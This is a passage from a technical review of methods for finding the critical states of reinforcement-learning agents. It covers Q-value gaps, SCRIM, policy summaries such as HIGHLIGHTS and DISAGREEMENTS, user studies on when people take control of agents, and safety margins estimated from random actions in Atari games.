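Huang and colleagues preferred Q-values because commands are clipped, which can badly distort entropy. Suppose the simulator reduces every steering command above 1 to 1, and a policy draws commands from a bell curve centred on 20 with a standard deviation of 5. More than 99.9 per cent of the commands exceed 1, so the car almost always turns as sharply as it can. Yet the entropy of the commands before clipping is about 3.0, compared with 0.7 for a policy that picks uniformly between −1 and 1, so the predictable policy looks far more random. Q-values avoid this problem if the gap is computed using only commands within the limits.

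Maximum-entropy training also changes what the critic estimates. Its "soft" Q-values include the entropy bonuses that the policy expects to collect later:

Q_soft(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ × (Q_soft(s′, a′) − α × log π(a′ | s′)) ]

Subtracting the average cancels the bonuses for randomness if all actions lead to equally random behaviour, but not if a mistake leads to a hopeless state. In that state the policy loses nothing by acting at random, so it collects a larger bonus than it would after the right action.

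Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, constructed a small example of this. The agent picks a number between −1 and 1; negative numbers lead to a good state and the others to a bad one. In the good state, a second number within 0.1 of zero earns 1 and any other loses 20. In the bad state, every number loses 1. Without bonuses, the good state is worth 1 and the bad one −1, so the gap at the first choice is 1, leaving out discounting. With α at 1, the soft values are

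- good state: log 0.2 + 1 = −0.61
- bad state: log 2 − 1 = −0.31

The bad state now has the higher value because all of its actions are equally good. The gap shrinks to 0.15, and the action with the highest soft Q-value is a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent with soft actor-critic, and it settled on the wrong half of the range. An agent trained with proximal policy optimization, a common method that doesn't include entropy in its values, found the right half.

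The same thing happened when a simulated vehicle was about to leave its path. The soft Q-values were high over a wide region of actions, but a second critic, trained on the same data without the entropy term, showed that only a small region was good. A gap based on the first critic would understate how critical that state was. Huang and colleagues took their gaps from a soft actor-critic agent, so entropy bonuses may have shifted some of their scores. A second critic like the one Zhang and colleagues trained would remove the problem but require more training. Karino and colleagues avoided it by setting the entropy bonus to zero when they used soft actor-critic.

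### Continuous actions

Huang and colleagues used a simulated car that steers by choosing a number between −1 and 1, which sets the change in steering angle. They divided this range evenly into 200 values and applied the ordinary formula. For a single smooth control, 200 values are enough to approximate the average over the whole range, but the result also depends on the range's endpoints.

Suppose the best action is a = 0 and the Q-value falls away on both sides:

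Q(s, a) = Q₀ − k × a², for a between −w and w

The highest Q-value is Q₀. The average of a² over the range is

(1/2w) × ∫ a² da from −w to w = w²/3

so the average Q-value is Q₀ − k × w²/3, and the gap is

G(s) = k × w²/3

Doubling the permitted range therefore quadruples the gap. If k is 12, the gap is 4 when the car can choose from −1 to 1 and 16 when it can choose from −2 to 2, even though the road and the best action are the same and a good driver would never use the extra range. The number of divisions matters much less once it is large. When w is 1, 200 evenly spaced values, including both ends, give 0.337 × k, close to the exact 0.333 × k, while five values give 0.5 × k.

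Widening the action range can change which states look most critical, because Q-values have different shapes in different states. If they all had the shape above, every gap would grow by the same factor and the order would stay the same. For example, one state might have k = 3, while in another, steering up to 0.5 either way doesn't lower the Q-value but steering more sharply lowers it by 10. On a range from −0.5 to 0.5, the gaps are 0.25 and 0, so the first state looks more critical. Widening the range to −1 to 1 changes the gaps to 1 and 5, which reverses the order.

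An evenly spaced grid also becomes impractical when an agent controls several things at once. In Walker2d, a simulated pair of legs with six motors, 200 settings per motor would make 64 trillion combinations. Karino and colleagues instead drew 1,000 actions uniformly at random and calculated the variance of their Q-values. Random sampling is less suited to the gap than to the variance, because the gap depends on the highest Q-value. If only one combination in 10,000 works, a sample of 1,000 will miss it about 90 per cent of the time, and the computed gap may be near zero in a state where precision is essential. Adding the policy's own action to the sample reduces this risk and takes little extra computation, provided the policy has learned an action that works there.

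It is harder to decide whether to count extreme actions at all. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a car on a straight, empty road. A sudden turn could send it into a wall, but most changes of speed or direction are harmless, so the variance may be low. The paper suggests weighting each action by the probability that the agent takes it, which might be closer to what people mean by critical. With those weights applied to its average, the gap would become the policy-weighted loss, which is close to zero nearly everywhere for an agent that almost always acts well, even at the edge of a cliff. A compromise is to consider actions near the one the agent intends, since these are the errors it is most likely to make.

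### SCRIM, a measure for policies without Q-values

Many robots learn by imitation. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form, a network learns to reproduce an expert's demonstrated actions. It uses no reward, learns no Q-values, and may output a single action without probabilities. In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose a score for such policies, the State Criticality Measure (SCRIM), based on the harm a small error could do.

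They freeze the imitation policy and train a second one, the adversary, to make it fail. At each step, the adversary adds a disturbance δ to the robot's action, but can't change any coordinate by more than a limit ε. Soft actor-critic trains the adversary together with a critic. A run earns −1 if the robot succeeds and 0 otherwise, so higher values are worse. For each state in the demonstrations, the score is

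ΔQ(s) = Q(s, a_E + δ) − Q(s, a_E)

where a_E is the expert's action. If the critic gives the expert's action a value of −0.9 and the disturbed action −0.3, the score is 0.6. Leaving aside discounting and entropy bonuses, this means that a small error would lower the chance of success from 90 to 30 per cent. Both values assume that the adversary continues to interfere in later steps, so they describe a more hostile future than the robot would normally face.

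The limit on disturbance size must be large enough to affect performance but not so large that every state looks fragile. Ciftci and colleagues tested several limits in StackCube, where a simulated arm places one cube on another, by adding random disturbances at every step. On a scale where actions run from −1 to 1, disturbances of up to 0.001 lowered success from 72 to 64 per cent, those of up to 0.005 lowered it to 24 per cent, and those of up to 0.02 lowered it to zero. They chose a limit of 0.005 for this task and 0.20 for Hammer, in which the arm picks up a hammer and drives in a nail.

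SCRIM uses the worst small error, while the gap averages over errors of all sizes. To test whether this matters, Ciftci and colleagues had an adversary disturb the robot only at its highest-scoring steps, which made up 5 to 30 per cent of all steps, depending on the task. This lowered the success rate by 13 percentage points in three tasks and by 20 in Hammer. When the adversary acted at the same number of randomly chosen steps, the success rate fell by only 1 to 6 points. Uniform random disturbances of the same size at the high-scoring steps barely changed it.

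A gap calculated over the same small range would therefore probably have missed these states. Random errors in several coordinates partly cancel, while an adversary can make them add up. If a loss is proportional to the square of the sum of four errors, each between −ε and ε, the worst case is 12 times the average. But the same adversary helped define the scores, so the test doesn't show that the robot's natural errors do damage in the same places.

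More independent evidence comes from using the scores to train new policies. Ciftci and colleagues gave demonstration states with higher scores more weight in training, then did the same using the gap and the variance instead of the scores. They adjusted the weights to be equally concentrated on a few states for each measure. The table shows success rates in per cent over 100 runs. In TurnFaucet the arm turns a tap, and in PegInsertion it fits a peg into a hole.

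| Weighting | StackCube | TurnFaucet | PegInsertion | Hammer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 68 | 39 | 26 | 61 | 48.5 |
| Q-value gap | 74 | 33 | 10 | 67 | 46.0 |
| Variance | 77 | 44.6 | 10 | 65 | 49.2 |
| SCRIM | 91 | 47 | 25 | 83 | 61.5 |

In a Hammer demonstration, SCRIM peaked just before the grasp, while the arm was lining up with the handle. Poor alignment at this point can make the hammer fall later. The gap and the variance peaked during contact instead.

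The averages clearly favour SCRIM, but some of its advantage may come from better training data. The critic used to compute the gap and the variance learned only from runs of the undisturbed imitation policy. In Hammer that policy is deterministic, so its runs gave the critic almost no evidence about other actions, yet both measures average over the full range of actions. The adversary's critic learned from disturbed actions close to those it later scored.

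The choice of limit also affects the result. In StackCube, SCRIM weighting reached 73, 77 and 73 per cent with limits of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, about the same as the 74 per cent for weighting by the gap. In TurnFaucet, a limit of 0.01 gave 37 per cent, slightly below the 39 per cent for equal weights. SCRIM's lead over the older measures in StackCube therefore depends on a well-chosen limit, although Ciftci and colleagues call the method robust over a broad range of limits.

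They also motivate the weighting by proving that, for an idealised version of the score, the return lost through imperfect imitation is at most a constant times the average product of the score and the squared imitation error, plus small terms. The proof assumes that values change smoothly with the action and that no slight change to the expert's action would improve it. The smoothness assumption is doubtful when a gripper touches an object, because a tiny shift can determine whether the grip holds.

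SCRIM needs far more interaction with the environment than reading Q-values from an existing critic. In simulation, the adversary trained for between 100,000 and 1 million steps, depending on the task. On a real robot arm, 50 runs were enough for stacking cubes and 150 for hanging a roll of tape on a hook. Retraining with the resulting weights raised the number of successful runs out of 25 from 14 to 19 for stacking, a difference that could be due to chance, and from 14 to 22 for hanging the tape. Each adversarial run pushed the robot towards failure, which is acceptable when it is handling cubes or tape but would not be for a car in traffic. To avoid causing failures on the real arm, Ciftci and colleagues also rebuilt the cube demonstrations in a simulator and trained the adversary there. The scores correlated with those from the real arm and again peaked around grasping and placement.

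## Do people judge an agent better after seeing its critical states?

Finding an agent's critical states is useful only if people draw the right conclusions from them. Huang and colleagues assume that the person knows the task well enough to have her own idea of which states are critical. She compares it with the states the agent treats as critical and looks for three kinds of error:

- a false negative, which is a state that she considers critical but the agent doesn't, such as a red light
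- a false positive, which is a state that only the agent treats as critical, such as one where a car slows down although the vehicle in front is still far away
- a wrong action in a state that both treat as critical

Any of these can be a reason not to deploy the agent.

### The three-case argument

If the person finds no obvious error, she may deploy the agent but keep watch over it. What she has seen should then help her decide when to take control, because any state the agent meets falls into one of three cases:

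1. She doesn't consider the state critical. She doesn't mind which action the agent takes, so she leaves it alone.
2. She and the agent both treat the state as critical. She has already seen and approved what the agent does there, so she leaves it alone.
3. She considers the state critical but the agent doesn't. She failed to notice that it was missing when she approved the agent, and she should take control immediately.

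Someone who hasn't seen the agent's critical states can't tell case 2 from case 3, because in both the action matters to her and she doesn't know whether the agent will get it right.

The argument relies heavily on a short list of states. In case 2, the person has approved the agent's action only if she has seen that state or one very like it, and the procedure for the driving policies shows her ten states out of 1,000. In case 3, the agent may still act correctly. If it values braking at 10 and holding speed at 9, the gap is only 0.5, but an agent that always takes its highest-rated action will brake every time. She then doesn't need to take control, though doing so does no harm if she brakes too. Case 1 depends on her judgement of what matters, which may be poor in an unfamiliar task.

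### The Pong study

Huang and colleagues first tested how people react to each kind of error. They put together sets of critical states for Pong by hand, so that each set contained at most one error. They recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them among six conditions. Five groups saw different sets:

- a correct set
- a set with one critical state missing
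- a set with a clearly spurious state
- a set with a mildly spurious state
- a set in which the agent took a wrong action

The sixth group saw no states and learned only that the policy wins in 95 per cent of cases.

Before this, all participants had looked at six Pong situations and agreed that only two were critical. Afterwards they saw the same six and said whether they would take control in each. They also rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted the agent, whether they would deploy it and whether it needed their help.

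People who saw the agent take a wrong action rated it significantly worse on all three questions than people who saw the correct set, with p below 0.0001. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the conditions had the same effect.) Missing and spurious states didn't significantly lower any of the ratings. Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the agent the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple that an agent that can return one shot can presumably return another.

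This result fits poorly with the three-case argument, which relies on people treating a missing state as a warning. However, six equal groups would have had only 12 people each, so the study could reliably detect only large effects. Some participants may have noticed the missing state even though the averages don't show it.

The choices about taking control were also mixed. In every condition, people tended to take over in the two critical situations and not in the others, as case 1 predicts. But almost half of those who had seen the correct set still took control in a critical situation, when according to case 2 they should have left the agent alone because they had watched it act correctly in similar ones. They tended to take over less often than people who knew only the win rate. Those who had seen a wrong action took control more often than the correct-set group in one of the critical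 situations (p = 0.05) and in a situation that mattered only slightly (p < 0.01).

People who had seen a set with a missing or spurious state also tended to take over more often in the critical situations, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.11). The missing state was one where the paddle had to move up immediately to reach the ball. Someone using the set as intended would take over when a similar ball approached, but not in the other critical situation, which resembled a state in the set. The reported trend covers both situations, so people may have been uneasy about the agent without working out what it couldn't do.

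### The driving study

In their main study, Huang and colleagues used their two driving policies with similar crash rates, the less trained of which was slightly worse. They split 60 people into three groups of 20. One group saw each policy's ten critical states, another watched each policy drive for one minute, and the third saw how each policy acted in randomly chosen states. All participants then rated, for each policy, how likely they would be to take control in nine traffic situations, seven of them critical. The worse policy failed in at least two critical situations that the better one could handle.

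People who had seen critical states tended to rate the better policy higher on all five questions about trust and related matters. Those who had watched a drive also tended to rate it higher, but less consistently, and those who had seen random states rated the two policies about equally. In follow-up tests, however, the differences in ratings were not significant. In a separate test, people agreed more with the better policy's choice of critical states (p = 0.01).

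The clearest result was that people who had seen critical states were more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups did not distinguish significantly between the policies. This result directly supports using the Q-value gap, because the states were chosen with it and the policies were real trained networks.

The evidence comes from a single pair of policies, though, and the test combines the answers for all seven critical situations. People were more cautious with the worse policy overall, but this doesn't establish that they would take over where it fails and leave it in control elsewhere. The worse policy's critical states included two false positives and showed simpler traffic on average, and either feature might have made people warier of it in general.

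People who had seen critical states were also less inclined than the other groups to take control from either policy. Huang and colleagues count this as a gain in trust. It may mean fewer needless interventions with the better policy, but it could also mean that people leave the worse policy in control of the car in a situation it can't handle.

### Choosing between agents from short clips

Amir and Amir asked people to pick the better of two Pac-Man agents, a task with a definite right answer. Their program, HIGHLIGHTS, makes a short video of each agent from its most important states, which are those with the largest Q-value range. It runs the agent through 50 games and keeps the five most important states found so far. Each clip shows 40 consecutive states, including ten that follow the important one, so that viewers can see what led up to the decision and what came of it. After choosing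 a state, the program skips the next 50 so that the clips don't overlap.

Clips from different games can still show almost the same scene. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar state already in the video and replaces that state only if the new one is more important. An unusual scene can therefore stay in the video even if it is less important. Huang and colleagues used clustering for the same purpose.

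Amir and Amir trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average, respectively. Participants watched videos of two agents, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. In the first experiment, 40 people made these choices using HIGHLIGHTS videos, random clips, and clips from the start of each agent's play.

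The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with the opening clips. If people chose correctly 60 times in 100 with random clips, for example, they would do so about 78 times with HIGHLIGHTS. The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game agent. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the least trained agent with the most trained one, apparently because the better agent took more risks early on, so people who watch an agent only until they run out of time may misjudge it.

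A second experiment with 48 people replaced the opening clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. This time both versions beat random clips for every pair of agents, with odds ratios of 3.1 for the basic version and 5.2 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat the basic version only for the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game agents, with an odds ratio of 4.2.

The participants' comments suggest why the variant helped with that pair. Its video of the 200-game agent included a clip in which a ghost ate Pac-Man, and people often mentioned this when explaining their choice. The clip pointed them to the right answer, but good agents also get eaten sometimes, and one such clip could make a good agent look worse than it is. Amir and Amir recommend that summaries also show how likely each situation is, so that viewers don't give single events too much or too little weight.

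People were poor judges of how much they had learned. In the second experiment, they chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. After a similar mismatch between confidence and accuracy in the first experiment, Amir and Amir suggested that viewers of a short summary may think it sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out. A person looking for false negatives in an agent's critical states has the same problem.

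### Does it help to show what the agent looks at?

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) also tested HIGHLIGHTS-DIV in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, using neural networks that played the Atari version of Pac-Man from screen images. They changed the measure of importance to the best Q-value minus the second best. The Atari controller offers nine actions, some of which overlap, and two of their three agents clearly neglected certain actions. An agent that seldom tries an action has little evidence about its value, so the lowest Q-value, and therefore the range between highest and lowest, may be meaningless. The Q-value gap has the same problem, because the average includes the neglected actions. However, the new measure is zero whenever two overlapping actions, such as left and up-left, tie for best.

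Huber and colleagues also tested saliency maps, which colour the parts of the screen that contributed most to the agent's decision. They divided 134 people among four conditions, showing them important or random clips, with or without the maps. The three agents had learned from different rewards: the ordinary game score, eating power pills only, and the game score plus a penalty for being eaten. Participants chose the better player in each pair of agents. They also named up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for right answers and losing them for wrong ones.

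| Clips | Correct choices of the better agent | Average score for naming objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 1.5 |
| Random, with saliency maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| Important | 70% | 2.5 |
| Important, with saliency maps | 71% | 2.55 |

People who saw random clips without maps chose correctly only slightly more often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Important clips raised the share of correct choices to 70 per cent (p = 0.014). When all the clips had maps, the advantage of important clips was not statistically significant. Important clips had a clearer benefit for naming objects, both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003).

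The maps made no significant difference to either score. Huber and colleagues report that most participants didn't mention the maps when explaining their answers. One participant wasn't sure whether to prefer an agent that looked around the board or one that focused on a small area. When people described the agents' strategies in their own words, their average score was 1.5 for important clips without maps and 2.13 for important clips with maps, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088).

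Clips of important states don't help people answer every question about an agent. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people what different agents valued, such as whether a car cared more about speed or about being in the right-hand lane. In Pac-Man, with 159 participants after screening, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips gave more correct answers than those who saw randomly sampled clips (p = 0.002). In highway driving, with 127 participants, the difference was not significant. The researchers suspect that the highway task allows too little variety in how agents behave. Another possible explanation is that a lane preference shows up in ordinary driving, so random clips reveal it just as well.

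In both tasks, people did better when they saw bar charts that split the agent's Q-values by source of reward. A chart might show, for example, that most of an action's value came from changing lanes and little from speed. The total Q-value doesn't show this breakdown, so neither does the gap. Two cars could have equally large gaps in the same state, one because it is rewarded for avoiding crashes and the other because it is rewarded for keeping its speed up.

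### When two good agents look the same

HIGHLIGHTS summarises each agent separately, even when people have to choose between two. Amitai and Amir (2022) object in *I Don’t Think So* that two good agents may have the same most important states and take the same, correct action in each. Their summaries would then look alike even if the agents behaved differently in much of the task. For example, two self-driving cars might both brake perfectly in emergencies while only one keeps a comfortable distance from other traffic. If the summaries show different scenes, viewers can't see what either agent would have done in the other's scenes.

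Amitai and Amir therefore show people the states where the agents choose different actions. Their program, DISAGREEMENTS, works as follows:

1. One agent plays the game. In every state, the program checks which action the other agent would choose.
2. When the choices differ, the program lets the other agent play on from that state for a few steps, then rewinds and lets the original agent continue.
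3. The program compares the states the two agents have reached after the same number of steps and gives the disagreement a score.
4. The agents swap roles and the process starts again, because the one that plays determines which situations come up.

The score depends on how much better one of those final states is than the other. Agents can learn Q-values on different scales, so the program first rescales each agent's values to run from 0 to 1. For each final state, it then adds the two agents' highest values. If the agents value one final state at 0.9 and 0.8 and the other at 0.4 and 0.3, the totals are 1.7 and 0.7, and the disagreement scores the difference of 1. If two cars overtake a truck on opposite sides and end up in the same position, the disagreement scores zero, even if each agent gave the other's choice a low value.

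This score accounts for what happens after the decision, whereas the Q-value gap compares the estimated values of the actions in a single state. But it still relies on the agents' own estimates, and the program needs a simulator that can rewind.

Amitai and Amir tested the method with 74 people and three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a busy road and a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points, and the others averaged 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos, made with the best-minus-second-best measure, struggled to identify the better agent. Some viewers thought the best agent was indecisive because one clip showed its frog jumping between logs. People who saw videos of the agents' disagreements chose the better agent significantly more often for all three pairs (p < 0.0001 for the two pairs that included the best agent and p = 0.018 for the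 third).

Some of this improvement may be due to how the videos were displayed. The disagreement videos showed both agents on the same screen, starting from the same situation, while the HIGHLIGHTS group watched a separate video of each agent. The experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing disagreements from that of showing the agents side by side.

In a second study, 45 people judged which trait was stronger in each of two highway drivers. Disagreements led to significantly more correct answers for one pair of drivers (p = 0.014), mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. For the other pair, disagreements led to somewhat fewer correct answers on one question, but the difference was not significant. Participants had no clear preference between the two methods.

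Showing where two agents disagree is useful for choosing between them, but it can't reveal a mistake that both make. If two cars both ignore a pedestrian who is away from a crosswalk, they agree, so the person comparing them never sees that scene. Critical states could still expose the mistake if the set includes that scene or the person notices that it is missing.

Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, adapted the method to a single agent. Their program shows what happened after the agent's preferred action beside a simulation of what its second choice would have led to. In studies with 90 and 50 people, participants identified an agent's priorities better with both these videos and the charts of reward sources than with either alone. The comparison can show why a decision mattered, which a clip of the agent acting correctly may not.

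### User studies since 2025

Summaries based on critical states are now an established kind of explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists eight works on critical states and two on comparing policies. More recent user studies have mostly used the older summaries as a baseline for new methods. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), participants compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos with summaries written by a language model. They also used the summaries to recognise agents in short videos. The three agents moved around a small grid world, and one acted at random.

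*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compares fixed summaries with ASQ-IT, a tool that lets people describe a kind of behaviour and watch matching clips. Participants used ASQ-IT to look for faults in a highway-driving agent. It could help with false negatives, because someone who notices that a scene is missing can search for it in the recorded driving.

These two studies compare the older summaries with newer methods, so they can't confirm that critical states are more informative than random ones. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people faced a different decision. They gave feedback to an agent in a grid world and then assessed its updated policies, which the researchers demonstrated in several ways. None of the three studies repeats Huang and colleagues' driving experiment, so they neither confirm nor contradict its main result.

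*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (*Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, 2025) raises another objection, that selecting states by entropy or by differences in Q-values takes no account of what a viewer already believes. A passenger who is sure that a car will stop at red lights learns little from watching it stop at one, however large the gap in Q-values. Huang and colleagues had suggested a similar improvement in 2018, which was to work out how people generalise from the states they have seen and then show them more states, critical or not, to correct any mistaken expectations.

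## Does a high score predict a large loss when the agent acts at random?

The user studies measured how well people judged an agent. They couldn't show whether the states people saw mattered as much as their scores implied, because nobody had measured how much reward a bad action would lose in those states. A score such as the Q-value gap is usually an estimate from the agent's own network. Checking it requires letting the agent make mistakes in both high-scoring and low-scoring states in a simulator, and recording how much reward it loses.

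### Why testing only the high scorers isn't enough

Earlier researchers mostly tested such scores by interfering with an agent at the moments with the highest scores and measuring how far its total reward fell. They took a bigger fall as evidence that the score was more accurate. Grushin and colleagues describe several tests of this kind, including one used to compare older measures with EDGE, a score learned from returns. They object that these tests penalise false positives but tend not to penalise false negatives. These terms now refer to measured losses instead of a person's opinion. A false positive is a high score in a state where a mistake loses little reward, and a false negative is a low score in a state where a mistake loses a lot.

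Suppose an episode has 1,000 decisions and a mistake in any of 20 would lose the game. One score ranks all 20 at the top. Another ranks ten of them at the top and the other ten at the bottom. If experimenters randomize the agent's actions only at the ten highest-scoring decisions, the damage is the same for both scores, so they look equally good. Experimenters need to randomize actions at low-scoring decisions too to tell the scores apart.

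Huang and colleagues' comparison with human judgement can reveal some missed states, but it measures whether the agent and the person agree, not how large the loss is. It also can't reveal a state that both overlook.

### True criticality

Grushin and colleagues therefore defined a quantity to check scores against. The true criticality of a moment t is the expected drop in return when random actions replace the agent's next n actions:

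c(t, n) = expected return under the policy − expected return with n random actions, starting at t

The agent picks each random action with equal probability from all available actions, including the one it would have taken anyway. After n steps, it returns to its usual policy. The result is in units of discounted reward, so a value of 0.8 means an expected loss of 0.8 for any game or agent.

With n = 1, this is the part of the Q-value gap that remains after subtracting the policy-weighted loss:

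c(t, 1) = V^π(s) − mean of Q^π(s, a) = G(s) − policy-weighted loss

If the agent always takes the best action, the policy-weighted loss is zero and the gap equals true criticality. A high gap then predicts a large loss by definition, if the Q-values are exact. Experiments are needed because real Q-values are estimates, agents sometimes choose badly, and one random action may do much less harm than several in a row. In Pong, for example, 16 random moves can leave the paddle too far from the ball when a single one wouldn't.

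The measure uses random actions rather than an adversary that picks the action the policy rates lowest. That action might be harmless, in which case the measure would understate the danger. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023), an earlier two-page paper, chose random actions for a similar reason, because an adversary based on the policy would miss the same failings that the policy misses.

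A score can also predict the harm from one kind of error but not another. Ciftci and colleagues found that an adversary did real damage at steps with high SCRIM scores, but random disturbances within the same small limits barely mattered there. Someone worried about small random errors would therefore learn little from SCRIM.

### Estimating it in a simulator

An agent with six actions could take 16 random steps in about 2.8 trillion different ways, too many to try them all. Grushin and colleagues estimate the average from a sample:

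1. Run the agent up to time t and save the state of the simulator.
2. Let the agent continue under its own policy for h steps, and add up its discounted rewards.
3. Reload the saved state, replace the next n actions with random ones, and let the agent take over again. Add up the rewards over the same h steps.
4. Repeat step 3 with new random actions until the average is precise enough.
5. Subtract that average from the total in step 2.

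If the agent earns 3 when left alone and an average of 2.2 when disturbed, the estimate is 0.8.

The procedure as written assumes that the simulator can save its state and that the same actions always lead to the same result. The method fails only if both assumptions are false. If only the first is false, the experimenters can replay the episode from the beginning each time, which takes longer. If only the second is false, they can repeat step 2 as well and average the results.

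Stopping after h steps leaves out later losses. To choose h, Grushin and colleagues assume that the expected loss per step stays constant, at d. The full discounted loss is then d × (1 + γ + γ² + …), and the part after h steps is γ^h times as large. For that part to be at most a share e of the total, h must satisfy

h = log e / log γ, rounded up

With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 1 per cent, this gives 458.2, so each run lasts 459 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, 44 steps would be enough.

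The assumption of a constant loss is unrealistic when a single mistake causes no harm until much later. If a wrong turn loses the agent 10 points 600 steps later, the procedure records no loss. This omission barely changes the estimate, because discounting reduces those 10 points to about 0.02. The larger problem here is that discounted return gives so little weight to a distant disaster. Grushin and colleagues considered leaving out the discount but decided it would be unfair to judge an agent on a total it hadn't learned to maximise.

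The number of trials depends on how much the losses vary. The procedure runs at least ten trials and stops once the margin of error, at 95 per cent confidence, is no more than 0.2. This takes about 100 trials if the losses have a standard deviation of 1, and nearly 400 if the standard deviation is 2.

This rule assumes that the losses follow a bell curve, which makes it unreliable for rare disasters. Suppose random actions lose 10 points in one trial out of 20 and nothing in the others. The true criticality is 0.5, but there is a 60 per cent chance that none of the first ten trials shows a loss. The measured variation is then zero, so the procedure stops and records zero as the true criticality, which puts a false negative in the data used as ground truth.

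Another error is possible with one of the two kinds of agent in their experiments, because its software adds noise to the Q-values even after training. The agent can therefore act differently when it sees the same screen twice, but Grushin and colleagues ran step 2 only once per state because the games themselves are deterministic. The return from that run may differ from the agent's average return, and the 0.2 limit doesn't cover the difference.

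### From a quick score to a safety margin

Collecting the data for two games and two agents per game took about a week on a desktop computer with one graphics card. These simulations are too slow to run in the middle of a task, but an agent can instead compute a proxy criticality, which is any score that needs only its present and past observations, such as the Q-value gap. Grushin and colleagues used the range of Q-values or of log-probabilities as their proxy.

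To relate the proxy score to true criticality, they ran 1,000 episodes for each agent and studied one moment from each. In 500 episodes they picked the moment at random, to catch false negatives among the many low-scoring states. Most scores in ordinary play are low, so a random sample would contain few high ones. In the other 500 episodes they therefore picked the moment whose score was furthest from any score already in the sample. For each moment they recorded the proxy score and estimated the true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions.

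For each number of actions, they plotted the pairs with the proxy on the horizontal axis and true criticality on the vertical axis. They smoothed the points with a kernel density estimate, which replaces each point with a small hill and adds the hills together. A vertical slice through the smoothed plot shows how true criticality varies among states with roughly the same score. In each slice they marked the level below which 95 per cent of the distribution lies, then joined these marks to form the 95th percentile curve.

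A safety margin, derived from the curves, is the largest number of random actions for which the expected loss stays within a tolerance set by the user, with about 95 per cent confidence. The loss must also stay within the tolerance for every smaller number that the researchers tested.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the researchers tested 1, 2 and 4 random actions, and that the curves show losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 at a proxy score of 3. A user who can tolerate a loss of 0.5 gets a margin of 2 actions, because the curve for four actions is above 0.5. With a tolerance of 1 the margin would be 4, and with a tolerance of 0.1 it would be zero. Once the curves exist, an agent only has to compute its score and look up the margin.

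The true margin at a tolerance of 0.5 might be 3, but the table can't show this because nobody tested three actions. Understating the margin is the safer error. The table could also overstate it when more random actions do less harm. If three actions exceeded the tolerance and four didn't, the table would give a margin of 4 when the correct answer was 2. Testing every number of actions would prevent both errors but require more simulation.

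The 95 per cent means that in about 95 out of 100 states with this score, the average loss from two random actions is at most 0.5. A single run from any of those states could still lose far more if the two actions are unlucky. The procedure averages the losses within each state, so someone who wants to avoid a single crash would need to know how those losses are distributed.

### Results from Pong and Beamrider

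Grushin and colleagues tested this on two Atari games, Pong and Beamrider. In Beamrider, the player pilots a ship and shoots at enemies. For each game they trained one agent with APE-X, a method that learns Q-values, and another with A3C, which learns action probabilities. The Pong agents won by almost 21 points, the maximum margin. The Beamrider agents averaged about 7,000 points, an intermediate level of skill.

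They describe the relationship between the proxy and true criticality as noisy and weak. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, a single random action had little effect unless the proxy was above 5. With 16 random actions, even states with a proxy of 1 showed a noticeable loss. But with up to four random actions, many states had a true criticality close to zero even at the highest proxy values.

In Pong the relationship was less regular. The A3C agent's proxy seemed to understate the importance of states with scores between 4 and 8, so loss didn't rise steadily with the score. This agent was nearly unbeatable, so an agent can play very well and still produce scores that predict loss poorly.

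Unexpectedly, the APE-X agent's 95th percentile curve in Pong was almost always lower for 32 random actions than for 16. The researchers found that random actions could leave the agent temporarily "confused", so that it lost a second point after regaining control. In some cases, this was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32. The Q-value gap accounts for only one random action, so it can't show how an agent will perform after a longer series of them.

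Grushin and colleagues report that safety margins have a much clearer relationship with the proxy than true criticality does. Part of this clarity comes from how they adjusted each percentile curve before building the table, so that it never falls as the score rises. If the curve drops from 1.1 to 0.9, they keep it at 1.1. This makes the margins more cautious, but it also partly produces their smooth decline, so that decline isn't independent evidence of a good score.

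They also removed the 5 per cent of moments with the highest scores, which were too sparse to give reliable curves. A deployed agent may therefore encounter moments with scores higher than any in the table, and these could be its most dangerous.

To check the 95 per cent figure, they built new curves from 800 of the 1,000 moments, again without the highest scorers, and tested them on the other 200. They ran 24 tests, covering both games, both agents and all six numbers of random actions. The share of test moments that stayed below the curve ranged from 93 to 100 per cent. It fell short of 95 per cent in six tests, and a shortfall of 2 points among 200 moments could easily be due to chance.

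The curves are therefore about as cautious as intended on average. They may be less reliable at particular scores, because each slice of the plot is based on far fewer states. Grushin and colleagues roughly calculated that the shortfall within a slice could be 8 to 10 percentage points, although they warn that this calculation isn't entirely reliable.

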